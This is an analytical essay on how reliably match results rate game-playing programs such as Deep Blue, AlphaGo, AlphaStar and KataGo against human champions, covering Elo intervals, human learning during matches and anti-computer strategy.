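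Kasparov did resign, though, and ratings are based on results. Resigning a drawn position is a mistake, and a rating estimate that corrects for it should also correct for the other mistakes in the match, including Deep Blue's. Schaeffer and Plaat report that the machine missed a draw in game one.

| Treatment of the 1997 match | Deep Blue's score | Elo relative to Kasparov |
|---|---|---|
| As played | 3.5–2.5 | +58 |
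| Game two drawn | 3–3 | 0 |
| Game two left out | 2.5–2.5 | 0 |
| Games one and two both drawn | 3.5–2.5 | +58 |
| Game two drawn, one drawn game given to Kasparov | 2.5–3.5 | −58 |
| Game two awarded to Kasparov | 2.5–3.5 | −58 |

Correcting both missed draws brings back the original score. The fifth row applies only if Kasparov missed a win in a drawn game, and commentators have been too quick to claim such misses. The grandmaster John Nunn was convinced in 1998 that Kasparov could have won game four by pushing a pawn on move 51. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014), the second part of a series, shows that White had a defence, which Deep Blue had already planned. The third part, *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2015), covers the match from game five and does report a missed win. The verdict on a position can therefore change as chess programs improve, so a rescored match is best used to test how sensitive the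 estimate is to one decision.

### The cheating allegation

Game two also led Kasparov to suggest, after game three, that human players might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves. Around move 36, the machine had avoided a line that would have won pawns but given him counterplay. He thought only the best players in the world could find such a move, and could not understand how the same machine then missed a simple draw.

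Schaeffer and Plaat think the explanation is obvious to chess programmers. Deep Blue spent roughly 15 minutes on the disputed decision, five times as long as normal, because its first choice had turned out worse than it looked. Its search went deep enough to find the reasons for the better move, but not quite deep enough to find the perpetual check. Albert Silver found in 2015 that three leading programs chose Deep Blue's 36th move. One of his readers objected, correctly, that this doesn't prove a 1997 machine found the move without help.

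IBM's logs are better evidence. According to the comments signed by Benjamin, the logs show that each move Deep Blue played was its top choice just before it moved, and Kasparov saw them immediately after the match. But Kasparov wrote in Time that May that he still had not received the complete printouts. IBM published the full logs only in 2000, after it had retired the machine, so nobody could check whether Deep Blue would repeat its moves in the same positions.

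IBM therefore handled the accusation badly, but the accusation was weak. Schaeffer and Plaat call it unsubstantiated, and the technical explanation accounts for both the good move and the blunder. Its possible effect on the estimate is also limited. Even if an arbiter had awarded game two to Kasparov, Deep Blue's estimate in the table would have been −58, well inside the original interval.

### Game six and Kasparov's state of mind

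The last game took less than an hour. On his seventh move Kasparov played a pawn move that experts knew to be a mistake, Deep Blue sacrificed a knight, and he resigned 12 moves later. Schaeffer and Plaat think he simply played two familiar moves in the wrong order. But Kasparov later said, in an account quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, that he knew about the sacrifice and expected the machine to avoid it, because programs of the time did not give up a piece without a concrete return. He said that when Deep Blue played it immediately, he realised the move was in its opening book, the store of moves its team had prepared.

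By Kasparov's account, he lost the deciding game to the grandmasters who prepared Deep Blue's opening book. The game should still count, since the book was part of the program, but it is very weak evidence of how well Deep Blue chose moves on its own.

Kasparov also wrote that game two had left a scar in his memory and spoiled his concentration for the rest of the match. Two observers, Schaeffer and Plaat, thought he looked beaten after game four, when the score was still level.

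The variance already includes ordinary changes in a player's form from one game to the next, but not the effect of a bad week, which affects several games at once and makes their results correlated. If the correlation between any two games were 0.2, the variance of the six-game total would double (1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2), and the normal approximation would give a range of about −250 to +620 instead of −140 to +313.

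If the estimate is meant to measure Deep Blue against a champion in his usual form, Kasparov's distress also biased it in the machine's favor. But if playing Deep Blue would have shaken most champions, that effect is part of what made it hard to beat.

Kasparov also blamed the setting, complaining that IBM controlled the site and that he was the only player a hostile atmosphere could affect. Schaeffer and Plaat accept part of this, because IBM was both his opponent and the sponsor, and paid the supposedly impartial officials. They add that the same arrangement had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. The audience was also on his side, and some of them booed the Deep Blue team after game five.

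### Why the missing rematch matters

Machines from the same team had lost to Kasparov in 1989 and 1996. The team built a better machine after each defeat, but IBM stopped holding matches after the 1997 victory. When the New York Times asked Joe Hoane of the Deep Blue team about playing Kasparov again, he replied that there were "a lot of great chess players", but Deep Blue did not go on to play any of them.

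Stopping after a win makes sense for a company, but it biases the evidence. A player equal to its opponent has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match, and a 62% chance of winning at least one of two such matches. People will remember the last match, and a developer that keeps trying until it wins will always end on a victory.

The bias is also easy to calculate. When a player wins a match against an equal opponent, it scores about 3.9 out of 6 on average, which converts to +104 Elo. Deep Blue won by the smallest possible margin, which converts to only +58. This isn't an exact model of what IBM did, because the 1997 machine really was better than its predecessor. Still, a narrow win followed by retirement is weak evidence that a program is stronger than its opponent.

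### Fan Hui's informal games

AlphaGo and Fan Hui played ten games. AlphaGo won all five formal games but only three of the five informal ones, which had shorter time limits. The usual score given for the match, 5–0, counts only the formal games.

The Alberta notes give two versions of the time limits. In the formal games, each player had either two hours followed by three 60-second overtime periods, or one hour followed by three 30-second periods. In both versions, the informal games consisted of overtime alone.

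| Games counted | AlphaGo's score | Elo relative to Fan Hui | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal only | 5–0 | No finite estimate | −15 upwards |
| Informal only | 3–2 | +70 | −306 to +502 |
| All ten | 8–2 | +241 | −39 to +635 |

Including the informal games changes the estimated rating difference from unlimited to +241. The 4–1 result against Lee Sedol gives the same figure, because both scores are 80%, but Lee was a much stronger player, so the performance ratings are far apart.

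The results are only weak evidence that AlphaGo was worse at fast games. If the time limit made no difference and the two losses fell at random among the ten games, both would be in the five informal games 22% of the time. Which games to count depends on what the estimate is for. A claim about AlphaGo's strength at slow time limits should use the formal games, provided that the players agreed in advance which games were formal. A claim about its strength in general should use all ten, and anyone who quotes only the 5–0 should say that there were other games.

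### What Lee could know about AlphaGo

Lee faced a similar difficulty to Kasparov's. Before the Seoul match, he could study only AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, which were five months old, and DeepMind had kept improving the program since then. Professionals who analysed those games gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, which corresponds to a rating 380 to 510 points below his. Even with a 10% chance per game, a program would score 4–1 or better only about once in 2,200 matches.

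The professionals may have judged the old program quite well. DeepMind's chart shows the Seoul version about 600 points above the one that played Fan Hui in October. Subtracting 600 from the +241 estimated from the Seoul match puts the October version 359 points below Lee, with an expected score of 0.11. The agreement with the professionals' forecast could be luck, since the +241 has a wide range, but it suggests that the forecast failed mainly because the program had changed.

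DeepMind was also unsure how the match would go. Chris Maddison, who contributed to AlphaGo, told the university that the Fan Hui games had given the team a reference point for the October version, but that they did not know how the new version compared with a player of Lee's strength. The lack of information still hurt Lee more, because AlphaGo did not need to prepare for a specific opponent. Lee's disadvantage probably inflated AlphaGo's score in the early games, before he had seen the new version play.

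The clock may have favoured AlphaGo slightly. The program used a nearly constant amount of time per move and also calculated while Lee was thinking, so he was often behind on time. The Alberta notes point out that top professionals are used to playing quickly, which makes a large effect unlikely.

### Kasparov's terms for a fairer match

The terms that Kasparov published in Time after his defeat amount to a proposal for a fairer match. Besides the ten games with rest days, he wanted an organiser other than IBM and all the money to go to the winner. He also asked to see, in advance, the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played, with his representative present, against a neutral player or another computer.

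These terms address several of the complaints about 1997. The logs would have let Kasparov study the machine, the rest days would have reduced tiredness, and an independent organiser would have removed IBM's control over the officials. One of Albert Silver's readers wanted to go further and give Kasparov as much data on Deep Blue as IBM had on him. That would have required many games, which a computer can play without rest.

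Winner-takes-all would only have raised the stakes. The larger problem with the terms is that IBM could have improved Deep Blue after supplying the logs, leaving Kasparov prepared for an older version, as Lee was. A fair match needs a rule against changing the program from the sample games until the last game, except for emergency repairs, which must be made public. The two sides also need to agree beforehand which games count and what happens after either result, so that neither can stop when it is ahead.

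Even then, ten games would have been too few for a precise estimate. If half were drawn and the players were close in strength, the 95% interval would have extended about 150 points either side of the estimate. Kasparov would also have been the only opponent under his terms, so the match could not have shown how Deep Blue would do against Karpov, as Schaeffer and Plaat had asked.

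## Anti-computer play and learning during a match

Ten games would also have given Kasparov more time to work out how Deep Blue played. The error ranges calculated so far assume that the human has the same chance in every game, which is doubtful for a champion who studies his losses with his helpers between games. If he improves from game to game, the final score is an average over several levels of skill, and the program's lead by the end of the match may be much smaller than the one estimated from the score.

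### How anti-computer play works in chess

Most of what chess players learned about beating programs was anti-computer play, which means choosing moves that lead to positions programs handle badly, even if other moves would be better against a human. An exploit is narrower. It is a repeatable strategy that beats a program through a specific flaw and would fail against ordinary competent players. Researchers later found exploits in Go programs by training other programs to look for them, but the chess players of the 1990s mostly aimed for positions that are also reasonable in games between humans.

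Those positions were hard for programs because their search stopped at a limited depth, a problem computer scientists call the horizon effect. Suppose the search covers twelve moves, counting both sides, and the opponent begins a plan that will win a pawn after twenty. For the first eight moves, the search finds nothing wrong unless the evaluation function penalises the early signs. By the time the search reaches the loss, the program's pieces may be too far away to prevent it.

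Slow plans work best in closed positions, where the pawns block each other and the pieces have little room. ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout* (2003) explains that a program cannot calculate far enough ahead in these positions to make subtle positional decisions, while a grandmaster recognises the pattern from experience and knows where the pieces belong. In open positions the pieces come into contact at once, and accurate calculation usually matters more than a plan.

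Players also tried to leave the program's opening book early. An unusual move, even a slightly inferior one, forces the program to rely on its own search at a stage when there are few concrete threats to find.

Evaluation functions gave most of their weight to material, so a human could also sacrifice a piece or a pawn for a lasting advantage that the program undervalued. In game one of the 1997 match, as Schaeffer and Plaat describe it, Kasparov gave up a rook for a less valuable piece and a pawn. He then traded pieces to reach an ending where he was still behind in material but Deep Blue's pieces had no good squares, and his pawns won the game.

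The programs' teams knew this and aimed for the opposite kind of game. According to Greengard's *X3D Fritz* (2003), computers almost always opened against humans by advancing the king's pawn because that tends to lead to open positions. Keeping the queens on the board also helped, since it made the calculations harder for the human.

### Kasparov's recovery in 1996

In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue gave up a pawn to break up Kasparov's pawn structure and expose his king. Kasparov might have played the same move, but he believed that no computer could judge such long-term benefits. In *The day that I sensed a new kind of intelligence*, Kasparov recalls that he was stunned and lost the game. He later discovered that the machine had calculated six moves ahead, to the point where it won the pawn back, rather than making a long-term judgement.

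This reassured Kasparov, because it meant that Deep Blue still had the usual weaknesses of computers. In the remaining five games he tried to give it nothing concrete to calculate towards. If it found no way to win material or attack the king, he wrote, it drifted without a plan. Once, he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. A human would have seen that the change was meaningless, but the machine could not usefully compare the position with those in its database, and it failed to find a good plan by calculation. Kasparov thought his biggest advantage may have been that he could work out the machine's priorities and adjust to them, while it could not do the same with his.

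After the loss, he won one game, drew two and won the last two. His 4–2 total converts to a lead of 120 Elo points, but his 4–1 score in the last five games converts to 241. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, most observers thought he had become stronger as the match went on and would have dominated a longer one.

The order of the results gives this view some support. Kasparov's one loss, two draws and three wins could have come in 60 orders, all equally likely if his chances never changed and we ignore the advantage of playing White. If we multiply each game's score by its game number and add up the products, 7 of the 60 orders (12%) give a total at least as high as the real one. That is weak evidence on its own, but Kasparov also explained what he had learned and how he used it, so learning is probably the right explanation.

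### The cost of unfamiliar openings in 1997

Kasparov prepared for the rematch along the same lines. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he says he followed the conventional advice to avoid early confrontations, play slowly, outmanoeuvre the machine and wait for positional mistakes. This worked perfectly in game one but did not work in any later game.

Kasparov's results against Deep Blue got worse over the course of the 1997 rematch. He won the first game, lost the second, drew three and lost the last. IBM's improvements are a large part of the reason, because they made his knowledge from 1996 partly out of date. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the biggest progress was in the evaluation function, where the team had worked on the kinds of position that computers were known to play badly.

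Kasparov's choice of openings also hurt him. In game two, with Black, he chose a passive line of the Ruy Lopez because it leads to closed positions, but Deep Blue outplayed him in the closed position that resulted. In game four he used an opening he had never played in a tournament, and in game six he chose the Caro-Kann, which he rarely played against humans. A commentator noticed that his openings with Black were favourites of his great rival Anatoly Karpov. Kasparov had worked hard on playing against the two openings he lost with, but had little experience of playing them himself. Schaeffer and Plaat concluded that he had handicapped himself by avoiding the positions he felt most comfortable in.

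Kasparov scored two points from three games with White and half a point from three with Black. Moving first would normally account for about 0.3 of that 1.5-point difference. The rest is consistent with the unfamiliar openings having hurt him, although three games with each colour are too few to rule out luck.

Deep Blue's performance rating of 2853 assumes that it faced a 2795 player, but Kasparov earned his 2795 with his normal openings. If the substitute openings he used against Deep Blue made him play like a 2700 player, the same score would give Deep Blue only 2758. When anti-computer play works, the performance rating is too low instead, because the opponent is more dangerous to the program than his rating suggests.

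### Game three against X3D Fritz

Kasparov had more success with the same approach in November 2003, when he played four games in New York against X3D Fritz, a version of the commercial program Fritz. He played on a virtual board that he viewed through special glasses. He drew the first game and lost the second.

In game three, Kasparov closed the position on his sixth move. Mueller (2003), in *Kasparov,G (2830)*, thought that Fritz's pawn move in reply to Kasparov's seventh was perhaps already the losing mistake, because it kept the position closed and the program did not understand it at all. Fritz could get counterplay only by advancing its kingside pawns, which, as ChessBase reported, it never did. Instead, it moved a bishop forward one square and then back again while Kasparov prepared to break through on the queenside. Its operators resigned on move 45, when its own evaluation still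 put it only about a pawn and a half behind.

This is a clear case of the horizon effect. Kasparov's extra pawn was going to become a queen or win decisive material, but the gain was too far away to show up fully in the evaluation. The Washington Times chess column (2003) compared the game with one that grandmaster Samuel Reshevsky lost from a similar position, and judged that few humans of any strength would have failed as Fritz did.

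The game is weaker evidence about computers in general. After Fritz's fifth move, David Levy, a chess master who had played matches against programs since the 1970s, expected it to lose. But he wrote for ChessBase that some other programs might well have found the right plan with the pawns, and he blamed the Fritz team for letting the program into a blocked position. A team that changed its opening book to avoid such positions could have improved its results against Kasparov without making the program any better at playing them.

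A player's advantage over programs could disappear within five years. Levy beat Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984 but lost 0–4 to Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, in 1989.

Even a suitable position did not guarantee a good result. Kasparov got the closed game he wanted in game two as well, but Fritz surprised the commentators by finding moves strong human players were suggesting. With about twelve minutes left for eight moves, Kasparov overlooked a simple tactic and lost. Levy partly blamed the virtual board. Kasparov had to call out his moves, so he never saw the position with the piece lifted off its square, which would have given him a last chance to notice the mistake.

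Levy thought Kasparov could have won all of the first three games, but the match ended 2–2 (ChessBase, *Kasparov vs X3D Fritz match finishes 2-2 after game four draw*, 2003). The estimated rating difference is zero, and the exact method, which treats each game as two half-point tosses, gives an interval of 292 points either side.

### Lee Sedol's first three games

Lee Sedol also began by looking for weaknesses. In the commentary Google published after each game, the professional Michael Redmond said Lee had arguably not played in his true style in the first two games. Another professional, Yoo Changhyuk, thought Lee had tried difficult moves to unsettle AlphaGo in game one, then switched to safe play in game two before making mistakes in overtime.

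If looking for weaknesses had been Lee's main problem, he should have done better when he stopped. Redmond thought Lee was definitely playing his own game in game three, but Lee lost that one too. However, according to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, Lee wrote in his memoir that he chose an aggressive opening for that game because he expected the program to handle it badly. His play in game three could therefore have been both his natural style and his best guess at the program's weakness.

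Late in game three, when his position was already lost, Lee Sedol made a few unusual moves to understand more about AlphaGo, according to the commentator Lee Hyunwook. Even a lost game can therefore improve a human's chances in the next one.

### Lee's win in game four

Game four repeated the first eleven moves of game two, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016). AlphaGo played Black and built a large sphere of influence in the centre. Lee took secure territory first and then invaded the centre at the last moment, an approach Go players call amashi. In *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, Garlock (2016) quotes Redmond as saying Lee had been trying this since game two without success.

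AlphaGo was ahead when Lee placed a stone in the middle of its area on move 78. A member of the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto that the program had estimated the chance of someone playing there at one in ten thousand. AlphaGo's search concentrated on moves to which its policy network gave a high probability, so it had probably searched this one very little before Lee played it.

AlphaGo went wrong with its reply, move 79. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said on Twitter that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and that the figure fell sharply only around move 87. So AlphaGo badly misjudged its position for about eight moves, counting both players. Hassabis's posts appear in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI*.

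According to the British Go Association, AlphaGo played strange moves late in the game that cost it points, while Lee, already in overtime, answered accurately. This was probably because AlphaGo chose moves by their estimated chance of winning rather than by the points they would gain. When every sensible move appears to lose, such a program may choose a bad move that works only if the opponent replies wrongly. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

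Move 78 may not have been sound, though spectators called it brilliant. After a careful review, Redmond was convinced that it didn't work and had won only because AlphaGo answered it badly. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), the later open-source program KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after the move, which supports his conclusion.

This fits Lee's own account. He told reporters after the game that AlphaGo had shown "some kind of bug" in unexpected positions, according to The Korea Times (2016). In his memoir, he says that he meant the move to cause a calculation error and would not have played it against a human. By his own description it was anti-computer play, but that doesn't make it an exploit, because he never showed that he could repeat it.

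DeepMind could not immediately say what had gone wrong. David Silver, the lead researcher, said in a statement published by beSUCCESS that it was hard to predict where the holes in AlphaGo's knowledge would be, and hard to find them through internal testing alone. In June 2016 his colleague Aja Huang showed a slide with two possible causes, according to notes in the forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* (wineandgolover, 2016). The right answer might have been too deep in the search, or the value network might have had too few similar positions in its training data. Huang said that the latest version played the position correctly, apparently because of further training. Correcting one position gives little evidence about others, and someone in the audience asked how many similar holes remained.

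### Had Lee learned to beat AlphaGo?

Lee's win after three losses is hardly evidence that he learned during the match. Suppose his chance of winning was the same in every game. Given that he won exactly one, the win was equally likely to be any of the five, so it would fall in game four or five 40% of the time.

No other sequence of results in Seoul could have settled the question either. In five games without draws, the pattern that most strongly suggests learning is two or three human wins, all at the end. Given that number of wins, the pattern still has a probability of 1/10 if the human's chance of winning is constant. Reaching 1/20 takes at least six games, with three losses followed by three wins.

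Silver has offered an explanation that doesn't require Lee to have learned during the match. He recalled that the team knew AlphaGo fell into a "delusion", a serious misjudgement lasting tens of moves, in about one game in five, so he predicted a 4–1 result. If Lee could win only when this happened, his chance was about 20% in every game.

*Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* (Janjevic, 2016) reports that Lee thought AlphaGo responded badly to unexpected moves and had more difficulty with Black. The results barely support the claim about Black. AlphaGo played Black in games two and four, so a single loss at random would fall in one of them with probability 2/5. Lee asked to take Black in game five, so that game could not test the idea. He later wrote that he felt he had cheated in game four and therefore played the last game normally.

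The games themselves provide better evidence of learning. Lee reused an opening from game two and kept trying the same general strategy. Physics Today's *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that he avoided major mistakes in a game similar to one where he had made a key error. The commentator Song Taegon thought Lee could now read AlphaGo better, and correctly expected game five to be closer. Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned game two, but only about two and a half points behind at the end of game five.

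Margins are a poor measure of strength against AlphaGo, though. According to an analysis by the website Go Game Guru, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Go master salvages a victory* (2016), the program would give up points if its probability of winning remained favourable. A narrow loss to AlphaGo might therefore not have been very close. Redmond also saw AlphaGo make an apparent mistake at move 48 of game five, similar to the one in game four, and this may partly explain that game's narrow margin.

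Lee had also lost the match before game four. He had said after game three that the pressure was too great, and he may have played more freely once the match was decided. He probably learned something useful about AlphaGo, but we can infer very little about how much from his one win.

### How learning distorts the estimate

An invented example shows how much the human's learning could matter. Suppose there are no draws, and a human has a 10% chance of beating a program in the first game and gains two percentage points with each game. His average chance over the first five games is 14%, so the program's expected score is 0.86, which corresponds to a lead of about 315 Elo points. By game 21 the human's chance is 50%.

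| Game | Human's chance of winning it | Program's lead in that game | Lead implied by the expected total score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | +382 | +382 |
| 5 | 18% | +263 | +315 |
| 10 | 28% | +164 | +252 |
| 21 | 50% | 0 | +147 |

The total score lags behind the true difference because it keeps counting the early losses. If the human continued to improve at the same rate, his expected total score would not be even until game 41. More games make the average more precise, but they don't by themselves give the true difference at the last game.

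Five results are too few to distinguish this human from one who never improves. The sequence in Seoul, where the human won only game four, has a probability of 8.9% on the rising schedule and 7.7% if the chance of winning each game stays at 14%, so it is less than 1.2 times as likely with learning as without.

The rise in this example is steady and happens whatever the results. Real learning can also depend on what happens in a game, in which case the games are not independent. For example, a human might lose every game until he finds a serious flaw, then win that game and most of the later ones. If he had a 10% chance of finding the flaw in each game, he would lose the first five games in 59% of matches, but a win in game three would make a win in game four very likely. After losing the first five, he would have a 52% chance of finding the flaw within the next seven games, and once he found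 it, the earlier 5–0 score would be useless for predicting later results.

The best measure of the program's strength among these numbers depends on the claim. The first few games show how a program does against a champion who has never faced it. For a comparison with human ratings, the later games are arguably better, because grandmasters earn their ratings against opponents who have studied them for years. A developer could reasonably object that the program should be allowed to learn too, but if its team retrains it between games, the score compares the two sides' preparation.

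### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Two later video-game programs played more than the usual handful of public games, with mixed results. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar played two professionals at StarCraft II, a war game in which both sides act at the same time. It beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) and then Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), both 5–0. Treating the ten games as one series against equally strong opponents gives an exact interval that starts at +140 Elo, so luck alone was not a plausible explanation.

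When DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, MaNa played one more game live and won. He repeatedly threatened AlphaStar's base with a small force, and the program kept bringing its army back to defend. The win may show a human finding a weakness after a month of reflection, but MaNa was also facing a different version of the program. According to DeepMind's account, *AlphaStar* (2019), the live version was a prototype trained for only seven days. It had to move a camera around the map, as a human does, while the earlier versions could take in everything visible at once.

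The earlier games had also made learning difficult, because DeepMind used a different agent in each one. MaNa couldn't be sure that what he noticed in game one still applied in game two. If AlphaStar was equally likely to lose any of the eleven games, its one loss would come last with probability 1/11. That is more suggestive than Lee's 2/5, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of MaNa's learning from that of the change of program.

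OpenAI Five, a program for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, had a much larger test. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, and OpenAI then opened it to the public for several days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams.

That score converts to a lead of nearly 900 Elo points over the average team that played, but that team was far below OG's standard. The 42 losses were to only 29 teams, so 13 of the losses were to teams that had already won at least once. The average team played between two and three games. If every team had played about that many and had the same small chance of winning each one, we would expect fewer than one repeat win in total.

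So some teams were much more dangerous than the overall score suggests. They may have been better players from the start, or they may have found a method that worked and reused it. They probably also played more games than average, which would give them more chances to win twice. Telling these explanations apart would require each team's results in order, including its losses before the first win, and not just the totals. The totals do show why a long record against many opponents can miss a weakness, since most of the 3,193 teams hardly had time to find one.

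### What a match would need to measure learning

Keeping the program unchanged matters even more in a match that measures the human's learning, because otherwise any change in the results could come from either side. The match also has to be much longer than an exhibition match. In the invented example above, the human's average chance is 19% in the first ten games and 39% in the next ten, and the difference of 20 percentage points is about equal to its standard error. A human could therefore improve from a 10% chance almost to parity within twenty games without a clear change in the results.

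To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% level, a researcher would need about 77 early games and 77 late ones. One champion would never agree to play that many, but eight players could supply 80 of each by playing twenty games apiece. Using several players would also show whether they all improve or one has found something the others missed.

Players might do better later in a match because they have become used to the time limit or the screen. To check this, the organisers could bring in new players of the same rating near the end, let them get used to the equipment, and have them play the same program. If the experienced players score higher than the newcomers, the difference is probably due to what they have learned about the program. The organisers could then have the experienced players teach the newcomers. A weakness that other players can quickly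 learn to exploit is a more serious problem for the program than one that only a single champion can exploit.

The program should also vary its openings, because a human who has beaten a program that always plays the same way can repeat the winning moves. These repeated wins are real, but they measure memory more than skill, so the organisers should report them separately.

Finally, the same players could face the next version of the program. Kasparov's experience suggests they would lose some of their advantage, because the approach that earned him four points from five games in 1996 worked only once in 1997.

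## Adding evidence from other games and from the moves

A week after the match in Seoul, members of computer-go, a mailing list for Go programmers, argued over whether AlphaGo's 4–1 win was statistically significant. Simon Lucas raised the question because a colleague from another field had suggested that Lee might have won 4–1 in a different week. Lucas believed AlphaGo was the better player. He asked for arguments against treating a game of Go like a coin toss, since each game depends on hundreds of moves.

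The colleague's suggestion was reasonable. With a uniform prior, Lee would have about a 7% chance of winning at least four games in a second match under the same conditions.

Other subscribers replied that the moves were better evidence than the results. Professionals, most prominently Redmond, had commented on AlphaGo's moves during the games, and one subscriber called this a far larger sample than five games. The last two games alone contain 460 moves, about half of them AlphaGo's.

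Moves carry information that results leave out. A program that wins after two lucky escapes is probably weaker than one that was never in trouble, though both score one point. But the hundreds of moves in a match aren't independent tests, because many are forced or obvious, and Lee and AlphaGo would both have found them. Another subscriber objected that an obviously bad move would normally have cost AlphaGo the game, so one such move in five games tells us about as much as one loss in five.

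The professionals were also judging a player who might be better than they were, so when AlphaGo made a move that a commentator would have rejected, he could not be sure which of them was wrong. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reported that Redmond found it difficult to say when AlphaGo was ahead or behind in game five. The professionals' approval is good evidence that AlphaGo played at professional level or above, but it cannot show how far above.

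### Deep Thought's games against humans

More games against humans would be the most direct evidence. The 1997 version of Deep Blue played only Kasparov, but Deep Thought had played many rated players. According to Regan, Deep Thought was the first machine to beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in regulation play and the first to earn a grandmaster-level rating, 2552. His list of major computer events includes 33 of Deep Thought's games against humans.

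| Deep Thought's opponents | Score |
|---|---|
| Long Beach tournament, 1988 | 5.5 out of 7 |
| David Levy, 1989 | 4 out of 4 |
| Grandmaster Robert Byrne, 1989 | 2 out of 4 |
| Miles, Renet and Valvo, 1989 | 2 out of 5 |
| American Open, 1989 | 3.5 out of 4 |
| Kasparov, 1989 | 0 out of 2 |
| Hannover tournament, 1991 | 2.5 out of 7 |
| Total | 19.5 out of 33 |

Deep Thought's thirty-three games give an error of roughly ±85 to ±120 Elo points, depending on the number of draws, compared with about ±226 for Deep Blue's six. Playing a variety of opponents also connects Deep Thought to the rating pool much more securely than playing one champion could.

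Carrying the rating forward to a better machine is difficult. Ken Thompson, who built the earlier chess machine Belle, had it play against itself at different search depths. Each extra ply, meaning one move by one side, added about 200 Elo points. In a later experiment, he and Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven plies. In 1990 Deep Thought's builders predicted that a search of 14 or 15 plies would bring their machine to a rating of 3400. But Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future.

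Seven years later, the evidence was still consistent with both readings. A 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Regan describes, puts a later version of Deep Thought near 2700 with an 11-ply search and Deep Blue at only 2700 to 2750 with 13 plies. At Thompson's 200 points per ply, the two extra plies would have put Deep Blue at about 3100.

An estimate that covers both possibilities would add 200 ± 200 points to a starting rating of, say, 2700 ± 100. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 2900 ± 224. This is about as precise as the estimate from the match with Kasparov, and averaging the two reduces the error to about ±160. But if the improvement is uncertain by ±400 points, the average has an error of about ±200, and Deep Thought's record adds very little.

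AlphaGo's predecessor is even less useful as evidence because the 600 points separating the two versions on DeepMind's chart come largely from games between programs. Chris Maddison told the University of Toronto that it is hard to know whether such measures are accurate until the program plays a human.

### Reaching human ratings through other programs

An anchor is a player or program of known rating used to infer another program's rating. If program B has played humans and program C has beaten B in thousands of games, C can be rated on the human scale without playing any humans. The method is easy to apply, but each comparison adds its own error, and an error in B's rating shifts every rating inferred from it.

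Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, needed such a chain for the Go program KataGo because they had found ways to beat it and wanted to know how strong it otherwise was. They used ELF OpenGo as their anchor, an open-source program from Facebook that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. They took the human ratings from Coulom's Go ratings website, where the top player was then rated 3845.

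| Program | Evidence for the step | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, first model, 80,000 visits | Assumed to be 400 points above the top human | 4245 |
| ELF OpenGo, final model, 80,000 visits | About 150 points stronger than the first model | 4395 |
| Original KataGo, 80,000 visits | Slightly stronger than ELF's final model at 1,600 visits each | 4395 |
| Original KataGo, 1,600 visits | An extrapolated loss of 834 points from searching less | 3561 |
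| Newer KataGo, no search | Won 27 of 3,200 games against the original at 1,600 visits, a deficit of about 823 | 2738 |

The first step is the weakest. Wang and colleagues assume that ELF OpenGo would beat the strongest human at least 90% of the time, but they acknowledge that this is not entirely justified statistically. The exact binomial method gives a lower bound of only 83.16%, or +277 Elo, for a 20–0 record. A lower bound of 90% would have required 36 straight wins. The bound also applies to the average of the four opponents, who ranked third, fifth, 23rd and 30th in the world, and the number one of 2022 was presumably stronger than that average.

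Replacing the assumed 400 points with 277 lowers every rating in the table by 123. The other steps have errors too. The last one has an error of about ±66 points even with 3,200 games, because the newer KataGo won only 27 of them. The fourth step assumes that each doubling of the search between 1,600 and 80,000 visits adds roughly 148 points.

None of this changes the conclusion for KataGo with a moderate search. Wang and colleagues estimate that it reaches about 4500 when searching 512 positions a move, so subtracting 123 still leaves it more than 500 points above the top human. The same correction matters more for KataGo without search, lowering its estimate from 2738 to 2615. For this case, they also cite a slightly weaker version that ranked among top European amateurs and professionals on KGS, an online Go server, which is consistent with the strength of a weak professional. They warn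 that people play less seriously online, that some may be using programs themselves, and that regulars can learn the habits of a program that never changes.

### One program with four different ratings

The same appendix contains a good test of how much the choice of anchor matters. Other researchers had attacked a copy of AlphaZero running at 800 visits. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo and learned entirely from self-play. This copy had never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength in four ways.

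| Anchor | Human level of the anchor | AlphaZero's lead over the anchor | Estimate for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo, level 10 | 10–11 kyu, a middling amateur | +2099 | 3174, about 300th in the world |
| Pachi, 100,000 simulations | At most a 4-dan amateur | +1230 | 3419, about 100th |
| Pachi, 10,000 simulations | 2-dan amateur | +1868 | 3813, close to number one |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | −209 | Slightly above Lee Sedol |

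The first three estimates span 639 points, although they describe the same program at the same setting. They differ partly because large rating gaps can't be measured directly. At an Elo difference of 1868, Pachi would win about one game in 47,000, so researchers have to add up smaller gaps instead. Go servers and the European Go Federation also use their own scales, which requires two more conversions. By the federation's formula, placing Pachi one amateur rank too high would raise AlphaZero's final rating by about 105 points.

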